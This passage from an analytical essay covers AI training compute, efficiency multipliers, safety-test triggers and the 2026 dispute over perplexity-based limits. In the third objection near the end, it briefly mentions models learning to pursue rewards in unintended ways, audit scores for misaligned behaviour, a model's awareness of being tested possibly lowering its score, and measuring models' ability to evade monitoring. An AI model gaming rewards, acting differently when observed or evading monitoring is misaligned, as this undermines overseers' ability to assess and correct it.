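| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model whose training cost is very uncertain. Excluding that model's family lowers the share to about 12%, but this figure is too low because the total still includes video research. These are also shares of spending, not operations. Experiments involve more waiting, debugging and failed jobs than a final run, so they get fewer useful operations for the same money.

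More recent figures come from Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with most going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, so the first-half split could already be out of date.

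Anthropic has also released a snapshot of its compute use during one week in July 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of the company's research and development compute, and research led by AI took about 12%. These figures don't show how much went to final runs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures meant to show the public how fast development is moving. If other developers published their allocations and listed final runs separately, much of the guesswork here would be unnecessary.

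Developers use the other 90% or so of research compute to find out which methods work, generate training data and test ideas at small scale before risking a large run. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that the compute needed to develop the more demanding ones doubled every year. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, treats experiments and researchers' labour as joint inputs to better software, where a shortage of either limits the usefulness of the other.

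The fraction of peak compute to count depends on the question. Final-run compute is relevant to the size of a company's next model, while all research compute is relevant to its ability to keep improving its models. Research compute was about 74% of OpenAI's spending in 2024. At an assumed average utilisation of 25%, it would come to 18% of peak, several times the figure for final runs.

### When the losses change the shares

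Let S be a holder's raw compute and u the fraction of it that becomes useful training arithmetic. The holder's share of usable training compute is then

share = u × S ÷ (the sum of u × S over all holders)

If u is the same for everyone it cancels, whether it is 6% or 60%. If it differs, only the ratio between holders matters.

The hardware differences look moderate. A single fast network can join up to 9,216 of Google's Ironwood TPUs, compared with 72 chips in one of Nvidia's GB300 racks and 384 in Huawei's CloudMatrix system. Google also writes much of its own software for TPUs. The network and software may give Google a small advantage in large runs, but PaLM's 46% utilization is too old, and too close to what others achieve on Nvidia chips, to show a big one.

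Huawei's position is weaker, mainly because of software, reliability and number formats. Memory bandwidth is not the cause, since its Ascend 910C can read about four bytes for every thousand 16-bit operations, slightly more than an H100. Huawei's model FLOP utilization (MFU) is 30%, compared with roughly 40% for Llama on Nvidia hardware. If Chinese developers used only Huawei chips, correcting for this difference would raise the American lead that Pilz and Khan found among top developers from 10:1 to about 13:1, still well within their interval of 6 to 18. Chinese developers also use many Nvidia chips, so the true correction is smaller.

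Number formats could add to the gap. The 910C handles 8-bit integers but not the 8-bit floating-point numbers that developers prefer for training, so a count of its 8-bit operations includes throughput that is useful mainly for inference. If American developers train in 8 bits and gain the 46% that SemiAnalysis' figures imply, while their Chinese rivals stay at 16 bits, a 10:1 lead becomes almost 15:1. Huawei has announced 8-bit floating-point support for its next generation, the Ascend 950, which should remove this handicap for new chips.

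An average MFU can obscure training runs that fail completely. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia for training, keeping Huawei's chips for inference. Huawei's own engineers had trained a very large model on Ascend chips that year, so such training is possible. But a developer without their expertise might get no frontier model from a stock of chips with substantial nominal compute.

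Differences in allocation may be larger than any of these. If two companies had the same chip stocks, MFU and research budgets, but one divided its research compute as MiniMax did and the other as OpenAI did, the first would have 70% of their combined final-run compute. The second could overturn that lead within weeks by pausing its experiments, whereas a slow network or unreliable chips would take much longer to fix.

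## What effective compute means

Birch had less usable training compute than Alder but more effective compute, because its efficiency multiplier was three. To find such a multiplier for real methods, a researcher has to compare two curves.

### Two curves and the gap between them

To compare the efficiency of two methods, a developer trains models of several sizes with each, using the older method as the reference. It plots capability against training compute on a graph where each step to the right multiplies compute by ten, then draws a curve through each method's results. If the new method is better, its curve lies further to the left because each level of capability takes less compute. The horizontal gap between the curves is the efficiency multiplier.

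In symbols, let f(C) be the capability that the reference method reaches with C FLOP, and g(C) the capability that the new method reaches. The multiplier m is the number for which

f(m × C) = g(C)

and effective compute is m × C. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using a method that needs only a quarter of the reference compute. Then m is 4 and the effective compute is 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nobody carried out the extra 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which are what the better method saved.

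One can also read the gap vertically, as the extra capability the new method gives for the same compute. Under the 2020 power law, with its exponent of −0.05, a multiplier of four lowers the loss by about 7%, so the same improvement looks much larger as a compute multiplier than as a reduction in loss.

The choice of reference method doesn't affect shares of effective compute if the curves are parallel, so that the multiplier is the same at every scale. If Birch's methods are the reference instead of Alder's, Birch's multiplier becomes one and Alder's becomes a third, and Birch still has three quarters of their combined effective compute when both train at full capacity. But the curves often aren't parallel. Suppose the reference is a third method whose loss falls with compute to the power −0.07. Closing the gap in loss between Alder's models and Birch's now takes 2.2 times the compute instead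 of three times. Birch's share drops from 75% to 69%, although neither company has changed anything.

### From image classifiers to language models

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, re-implemented well-known models that came after AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, and found that the compute needed to match its performance had fallen by a factor of 44. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, contrast this with an exercise by Andrej Karpathy, who took a 1989 program for recognising handwritten digits, kept the model the same size and modernised its training, which cut the error rate by 60%. Hernandez and Brown held capability fixed and measured compute, which gives a multiplier directly. Karpathy measured the change in error rate, and converting that into a multiplier requires knowing how fast the error would have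 fallen with more compute.

In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a scaling law to image classifiers to estimate how much algorithms, compute and data had each contributed to their improvement. They attributed 25–70% of the improvement to algorithms and 30–55% to additional compute, with data accounting for most of the rest. Because these ranges overlap, either algorithms or compute could have contributed more.

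Ho and colleagues applied the approach to language models. They start from a scaling law in which loss depends on the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that scaling cannot remove, and the other letters are constants to fit. They then replace N and D with "effective" values that grow as methods improve. The usual approximation for training compute then gives an effective compute of about 6 × N_eff × D_eff. If better methods make each parameter and each token twice as effective, the multiplier is four, as in the example above.

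In their model, the improvement depends only on the date, so two companies that train in the same year get the same multiplier. That is acceptable for measuring the pace of a whole field (the next section covers the measured rates) but useless for distinguishing Alder from Birch. The model also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining.

Tom Davidson and colleagues filled part of that gap in 2023 with the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to improve a model as much as a later enhancement does. Such enhancements include fine-tuning, better prompting, and access to tools such as a web browser. Most of the enhancements they surveyed matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute on the relevant benchmark, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the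 original training. A company that is good at making these enhancements can therefore appear much more capable than one would expect from its training compute, at least on the tasks the enhancements suit.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Lennart Heim, Konstantin Pilz and Tom Brown's namesake Nicholas Brown asked in 2023 what rising efficiency does to the distribution of capability.

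"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" counts both cheaper hardware and better algorithms as gains in compute efficiency, and describes two effects of those gains. Under the access effect, more developers can afford to reach a given capability. Under the performance effect, every developer gets more capability for the same spending, so the largest spenders can reach levels nobody had reached before.

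Suppose a leader trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and a follower trains with 10²⁵. If both adopt a method that multiplies effective compute by ten, the leader's effective compute rises to 10²⁷ FLOP and the follower's to 10²⁶. The follower can now match the leader's old model, but it still has one-tenth of the leader's effective compute, so their shares are unchanged.

| Who gets the tenfold gain | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | Ratio |
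|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 10:1 |
| Both | 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ | 10:1 |
| Leader only | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 100:1 |
| Follower only | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 1:1 |

The access effect matters more when the concern is a fixed danger, such as a model good enough to help novices make biological weapons. Epoch AI notes that with fast enough progress, novices would eventually have enough compute to train such a model themselves. The ratio matters more if the concern is one company dominating the rest, and it changes only when some developers get the gain and others don't.

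### When no single multiplier exists

A method can greatly improve one ability without improving another. Giving a model a calculator might improve its long multiplication as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would, but do nothing for its translation. Any overall multiplier is an average across tasks, so whoever chooses the tasks and their weights strongly influences the result.

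For some abilities the multiplier doesn't exist. A model that can take in only 2,000 tokens at a time cannot answer questions that require comparing the first and last chapters of a long novel, however much compute went into its training. In the notation above, f levels off below g(C), so no value of m makes the two sides equal. Treating the multiplier as infinite would give its holder 100% of the world's effective compute because of one ability.

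The online essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the usual measures of capability on the vertical axis have no natural scale. It compares the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 115 to 130. It likens prediction loss to reaction time, which is also not linearly related to intelligence.

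Effective compute partly avoids this objection. The multiplier is a horizontal distance, so stretching or squeezing the vertical axis leaves it unchanged as long as the models stay in the same order. But the multiplier can be completely different under two measures that rank models differently, as prediction loss and benchmark scores do for some well-known models.

### Effective compute as a trigger for safety tests

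Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, required the company to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. The policy defined effective compute as roughly the compute that would have been needed to train a model without any improvements in technique, and suggested tracking it through measures such as loss on a test set.

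A trigger set at a fourfold increase in compute goes off sooner if it counts efficiency gains. If raw training compute grows 5× a year, it quadruples in about ten months. If methods also become three times as efficient each year (an invented rate), effective compute quadruples in about six months.

However, loss would have been a poor trigger for testing the models that followed. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures that Anthropic released in December 2026, lists almost identical losses of 0.279 for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5. Effective compute inferred from loss would have barely changed across the three models, so only the passage of time would have triggered new tests.

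Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept the factor of four but applied it to performance on automated tests in the risky domains. It also required a comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. A third version, in February 2026, put more weight on risk reports that the company publishes every few months.

### The argument over perplexity

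In November 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers and setting shared safety standards. Laboratories could agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and wait to cross each one until they could better understand and monitor their models. A week later, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had called for laboratories to agree on limits of this general kind.

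Perplexity is useful because it sums up a wide range of abilities in one number, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It also doesn't reach a ceiling as benchmark scores do, and a sudden fall might be a sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, welcoming the data and publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. His first objection was that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, and the evidence comes from OpenAI's models. The losses below are OpenAI's measurements on its own code (lower is better), and the index scores are Anthropic's (higher is better).

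| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit on how low a model's loss may go would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, singles out the comparison between GPT-4o and o3 because their losses are about the same and much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning.

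The two measures can give very different results when converted into effective compute. Under the 2020 power law, o3's slightly lower loss is equivalent to only about 5% more compute than GPT-4o's. Converting index points requires knowing how much compute it takes to gain a point. GPT-4.5, a larger model, scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, and o3 scored 22 more. If the index rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and GPT-4.5's 10 points took ten times the compute, then o3's 22 points are equivalent to 10^2.2, or about 160, times the compute. If the 10 points took only twice the compute, the 22 are equivalent to nearly five times. Both the tenfold and twofold figures are assumptions, but either one puts o3's gain far above 5%.

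Anthropic's figures show a smaller reversal, in which an unreleased model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but scored slightly lower on the index (175.8 against 177.4). The two measures still generally move together, and Anthropic's lowest-loss model, from November, also has the company's highest score, 186.3.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much capability progress is not reflected in pretraining loss. Ivanov measured the perplexity of the pretrained models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, adjusting for differences in tokenization, and predicted ECI scores from perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. So about half of the progress (52%, with an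 interval of 35–75%) would have continued if perplexity had not changed. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to closed laboratories, especially if a cap on perplexity led them to put more effort into other improvements.

Comparing companies by loss is harder still. Claude 1, from 2023, has a published loss of 0.313, lower than the 0.732 of OpenAI's best unreleased model of November 2026, yet nobody believes that Claude 1 is the better model. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that losses vary with the test data and with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. These differences can also distort comparisons between one company's models. OpenAI's curve shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, but the company switched tokenizers in that period, which may explain some of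 the flatness if OpenAI didn't correct for it. Ivanov's adjustment shows that outsiders can solve the tokenizer problem when they have the models. For closed models, they would need the developers to run a shared test.

Perplexity can also mislead because it depends on confidence as well as accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model gets a better perplexity only if its accuracy rises enough to match. Suppose one model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 80%. Its perplexity is about 1.65. Another model answers 85% correctly but always gives its answer a probability of 99%. Its perplexity is about 2.01, which is worse than the first model's despite its higher accuracy, and slightly worse than the 2 it would get by giving "yes" and "no" equal probability on every question.

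According to 机器之心, Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could deliberately make its loss look worse to stay under a limit, without weakening the finished model. For instance, it could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training or add a second training objective. Customers don't choose a model for its low loss, so the developer would give up almost nothing, whereas a developer that wanted a low benchmark score would have to sell a worse product or lie. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is.

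The third objection, about safety, is that capping pretraining would probably make laboratories rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores in unintended ways. Anthropic's larger pretrained models showed less misaligned behaviour in its automated audits, with scores falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may have lowered its score. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

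The two companies disagree about loss, but Kaplan considers it a far better guide to capability than total training FLOP, because better algorithms have driven much of the recent progress. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish supported this view the same day, reporting that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A Claude model that advanced the frontier in 2026 was presumably more capable than Grok 4, so if it took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, its multiplier relative to xAI's 2025 methods was more than five.

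Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), thinks the largest Claude models probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods developed since then have a compute multiplier of about three, so an equally capable model would now take about 10²⁶.

That number is also the threshold in California's and New York's laws on frontier AI, so counting raw FLOP can miss some of the strongest models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes, without being able to see its rivals' figures, that it trains more efficiently than they do.

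## How fast training gets more efficient

Efficiency multipliers rise as researchers find better methods and better data, but published estimates of the pace vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2–6× a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives 3–60×. If a capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today, the requirement would fall to 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three years at 2× a year, but in less than seven months at 60×.

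Nobody observes software progress directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that researchers usually measure it the way economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that extra labour and machinery don't explain. They estimate how much capability should have risen because of extra training compute, and credit the rest of the increase to software. Any error in the estimated effect of compute therefore carries over into the estimate for software, and most disputes over these rates arise from this problem.

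Some studies report halving times instead of yearly multiples. If the compute needed for a capability halves every h months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) a year, so a halving time of eight months is about 2.8× a year.

### Catching up and moving ahead

Catch-up efficiency is how fast the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Researchers can measure it after the fact by comparing the training compute and release dates of models with similar scores. Frontier efficiency is how much more the leading developers get from their largest runs as their methods improve. It is much harder to measure because a direct test would require training a model with today's compute and the methods of three years ago, which nobody does because it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

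Matching a capability is easier than reaching it first, because followers know it is possible, can copy published methods, and can distil a stronger model by training on its outputs. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. This saving depends on the compute already used to train the teacher, so it would not have helped the first developer reach the capability.

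Catch-up efficiency affects concentration because it determines how soon smaller developers can reach a capability that only the leader has now. A follower limited to a tenth of the leader's current training compute can match the leader's current model once its methods are ten times as efficient. That takes about five years if efficiency improves 1.6× a year, two years at 3×, one year at 10× and under seven months at 60×. By then, the leader will usually have a better model.

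*The Closing Window* warns that regulators would have to keep lowering any threshold based on training compute, and that small, unmonitored clusters would eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. If a single consumer chip could train such a model, governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible.

Efficiency gains at the frontier change developers' shares of effective compute only when developers improve at different rates. If the leader's methods improve 6× a year and the follower's 4×, the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the follower's grows by half every year, even if they buy chips at the same pace. After three years, the ratio is about 3.4 times its starting value.

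### One law for many models

Ho and colleagues produced the best-known estimate in 2024, using their scaling law with effective values for parameters (N) and training tokens (D). They assumed that both values grow exponentially as methods improve:

N_eff = N × e^(p(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(q(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year a model came out, Y₀ is a reference year, and p and q are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. Putting the effective values into the scaling law gives the augmented version:

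L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−αp(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−βq(Y − Y₀))

A newer model can reach a lower loss than an older one of the same size trained on the same amount of text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If better methods increase effective N at a continuous annual rate p and effective D at a rate q, effective compute grows at a rate of p + q when raw compute stays the same, and the raw compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(p + q) years.

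The researchers collected more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and their own tests. Of these, 231 had a usable date, size, token count and loss on one of three standard collections of text. They tried about 90 versions of the formula, leaving out one model at a time and checking how well each version predicted its loss. In their preferred version, the required compute halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7× a year, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×, the source of the safety report's "2–6×". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists this halving time beside one of nine months for image classifiers, with an interval of 4 to 25 months.

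The interval is probably too narrow. Anson Ho later recalculated it with updated data and got 1.5× to 64×, but the central estimate stayed at about 3×. Versions of the model in which the exponents α and β change over time predicted the held-out losses nearly as well as the preferred version, so the gains could still depend on scale. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that growing compute, more than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured progress.

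The formula assumes that all developers are equally efficient on a given date. Whitfill argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) that this assumption can also bias the estimated rate, because developers choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. If the developers with the best methods also train on the most data, the fit attributes some of the effect of their skill to the data and underestimates software progress. If good methods let a developer use less data, the fit overestimates it. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% when skill and data had a correlation of 0.5, and at 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The size of the error depends heavily on how much skill is assumed to vary.

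Some evidence suggests that the 2024 figure of 2.7× a year is too high. The fit estimates how fast loss falls with the date, which gives βq, and then divides by β to get q, the exponential growth rate. Experiments that hold methods fixed put β at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit put it at about 0.04. A β nine times too small would make q nine times too large. Dividing the whole rate of 0.99 a year by nine leaves 0.11, which is about 1.12× a year and a halving time of more than six years.

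Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker later estimated a rate of 3× a year, with an interval of 2× to 40×.

A correction of the full size is also hard to square with what newer models can do. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model from five years later that took about the same compute to train and scores much higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The comparison implies progress of about 2–5× a year. At 1.12× a year, five years of better software would have been worth less than a doubling of compute. (The test scores include gains from post-training, so this is weaker evidence about the loss that Ho and colleagues measured.)

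Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dealt with the problem more directly by giving developers their own terms in the equation. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and predicted each one's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the same test:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + slope × log C + period effect + developer effect + residual

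Here y is the fraction of questions the model gets right and C is its training compute. Dividing the period and developer effects by the slope turns them into multiples of compute.

Efficiency gains shared by all developers totaled 7.5× between the first and last of three periods. The midpoints of these two periods are about 19 months apart, so the rate is roughly 3.5× a year. This is close to the 2024 estimate, even though the newer analysis used different models and a different test, and allowed for differences between developers. On a test of hard mathematics problems, the shared gain was 11×.

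Training efficiency varies widely between developers. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently, and Microsoft, which specialises in small models, 60.5 times. Among models from a single developer, after adjusting for compute and date, one at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Estimating a company's efficiency from one release would therefore be risky.

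Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold among the top models in their data. That growth explains why the best models of 2025 beat those of 2023, but compute may not explain most of the gap between two rivals in the same year, whose budgets may differ by only a factor of two. The equation also gives each developer one fixed effect for the whole period. If one company's methods improved faster than everyone else's, the difference would appear only in the residuals, even though it would do the most to concentrate capability.

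### The cheapest model at each level

Measuring catch-up efficiency takes less theory. One can pick a capability level and find the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The rate of improvement is the slope of a line drawn through these models' training compute over time.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability level fell, using models from 2023 to 2025. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Aaron Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which averages scores on about ten tests. The median decline across capability levels was 16× a year. When Scher used judgement to weight some levels more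 than others, the average was about 60×. Overall, Scher expected a 20× decline over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

The individual lines differ so much that any summary of them is unreliable. At one capability level, the compute needed fell at a rate of 30,000× a year, because a few models released within months of each other used very different amounts of training compute. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold drop repeated every month for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

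Critics of the MIRI result made a related point about Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which many people think were trained inefficiently and reached their scores through sheer compute. A line that starts at such a model falls steeply as soon as a competent rival appears, even if nobody has invented anything. A rerun without both models lowered the weighted average from about 60× to 44× and left the median at 16×, so the objection explains only part of the result. The objection still matters for concentration, because a lead built on wasteful training is much easier to catch than one built on the best methods and the most compute. A single rate therefore hides how catching up with Grok 3 differs from catching up with Claude.

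Choosing the model that used the least training compute at each capability level also selects outliers. A model can be selected because its developer is efficient, because it trained on a stronger model's outputs, because it did unusually well on the chosen tests, or because someone underestimated its compute. The choice of models makes a large difference in the data from Mertens and colleagues. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold over a little more than two years, or about 6× a year. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold over the same period, or about 60× a year.

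Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried several methods on one set of data. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, on the assumption that a model's score depends on its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. (The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach.) They then related capability to training compute F:

capability = k × ln F + b

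The slope k measures how much additional compute helps, and b measures the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within the same family, which share methods and data. Only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough information for this comparison, and their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×, each year.

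That result depends heavily on three families of four models each. The slope was 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. With the same yearly rise in b, the Llama 2 slope would give an efficiency gain of 4× a year and the Llama 3.1 slope would give 12×. The paper's other methods widen the range of estimates further.

| Method in the Rosetta Stone paper | Central estimate (per year) | Range |
|---|---|---|
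| Value of compute from Llama families | 6× | 1–50× |
| Value of compute from all models | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| Lines through the cheapest models | 10× | 2–400× |
| One regression on compute and date | 20× | 7–40× |

The second row is probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a slope drawn through all of them attributes some of the software gains to compute. The regression in the last row also has trouble separating compute from software, though its estimate is much higher. The researchers prefer the first method and treat the others as checks. All four methods show that software is improving, and three of the four central estimates are above the 2.7× from 2024, but the estimated rates differ by a factor of more than seven.

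### Training the same small model faster

In a public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants train a small language model to the same loss on the same kind of text with eight H100s, which removes much of the guesswork from measuring efficiency gains. The organisers record the code and training time of every winning entry. According to METR, 82 records between May 2024 and April 2026 cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes, a 33-fold speedup.

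The gain of about 30× works out to about 6× a year over those two years. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* instead gives 1.6× a year, because it spreads the gain over seven years of ideas. It does so because the competition in effect started from GPT-2, a 2019 design. Both rates are arithmetically correct, and the gap between them is a small example of catch-up. METR found that the early records mostly imported techniques already known elsewhere, so the contestants went through several years of the field's progress in a few months.

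From January 2025, most of the records seem to contain original ideas. They cut training time by a further 57% in about fifteen months, or roughly 2× a year. METR estimates that a 1% improvement took about $200 of labour in the early phase and $2,500 in the later one. These figures are rough because they rest on interviews with two contributors and AI-generated guesses about how long each change took. They also leave out the work of inventing the borrowed techniques. Still, copying techniques was clearly much cheaper than developing new ones. Even in an open contest, 10 of the 38 contributors produced 90% of the speedup.

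Gundlach also checked whether the entrants' gains came from needing fewer FLOP or from using the chips better. Nearly all the gain came from needing fewer FLOP, and everything else contributed only about 1.1×. This suggests that studies that count FLOP miss little of the gain, at least for small models on software that engineers had already tuned well.

The 1.6× rate is for fixed data and model size, so it leaves out two important ways of saving compute. Adding a rough allowance for better text and better use of it raises the total gain from about 30× to 300×, or 2.2× a year. The model is also tiny, with about 124 million parameters. Some of the techniques work only at that size or suit the exact loss that contestants have to reach, and the rate excludes improvements that help only in large runs.

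Nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), suggests this 600-fold saving might consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from more efficient use of the chips and 8× from better data. The split is a guess, but if the hardware figure is right, the other three factors together improved about 1.9× a year, which is in line with the speedrun.

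### What insiders report

The people who run leading laboratories know how much training compute they use, which outsiders have to estimate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency improvements were worth about 4× a year. He described a steady flow of "compute multipliers", many around 1.2×, some around 2× and a few around 10×. In 2020, his team had estimated 1.68× a year, the pace that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers.

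Byrnes doubts the newer figure of 4× a year. Seven years at that rate would be a gain of about 16,000×, which Byrnes considers absurd given how little the basic design of language models has changed. That may be too harsh, because Amodei was talking about the current rate. If progress had sped up smoothly from 1.68× a year in 2020 to 4× in 2025, the total gain over those five years would be only about 120×. Byrnes considers this reading too generous.

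Byrnes' complaint about double counting is more useful. Suppose a developer buys more chips, the network can't keep up, and utilisation falls from 60% to 40%. Engineers then get it back to 60%. Inside the company, that looks like a 1.5× improvement in software. Anyone who multiplies it by the growth in chips counts the same gain twice, because the new chips are now only as productive as the old ones were. The same double counting happens when an outsider has already counted a new chip at the speed of its faster number format and engineers then get that format working.

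Byrnes estimates that learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. His figure is much lower than Amodei's partly because it excludes data, longer inputs, reinforcement learning and better use of hardware, all of which he thinks matter. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports algorithmic gains of about 3× a year, but this figure concerns the cost of running models rather than training them, so it does not directly support Amodei's.

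Amodei's number deserves some weight because he has access to the measurements. But nobody outside Anthropic can check it, and Anthropic benefits if investors believe its methods are improving quickly. The number also combines discoveries made only at Anthropic with those that every leading laboratory makes at about the same time. Separating the two would be the most useful distinction for judging concentration.

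### The missing data on post-training

None of these sources properly covers post-training, which has produced many of the recent gains. To estimate a rate, researchers need to know how much compute developers spent on post-training, when they spent it, and what they gained, but developers seldom publish how much they spent. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave a figure of 3× a year, but described it as informal and offered no reasoning. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated that early reasoning models gained about 10× in efficiency on science and mathematics tests, but a yearly trend can't be calculated from that single jump.

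Studies based on loss miss the gains from post-training, while those based on benchmark scores include the gains but often count only pretraining compute. If a developer spends 10²⁵ FLOP on pretraining and another 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, counting only the first makes the efficiency multiplier twice what it should be. Benchmarks can also overstate newer models' capabilities, because developers train for the kinds of tasks being tested.

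In February 2026, Anson Ho, the lead author of both the 2024 study and the Rosetta Stone paper, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's newsletter. Ho's best guess was that training efficiency improves about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, counting all training compute, including post-training. Ho stressed that this estimate could change from one day to the next, and thought progress might have sped up in recent years.

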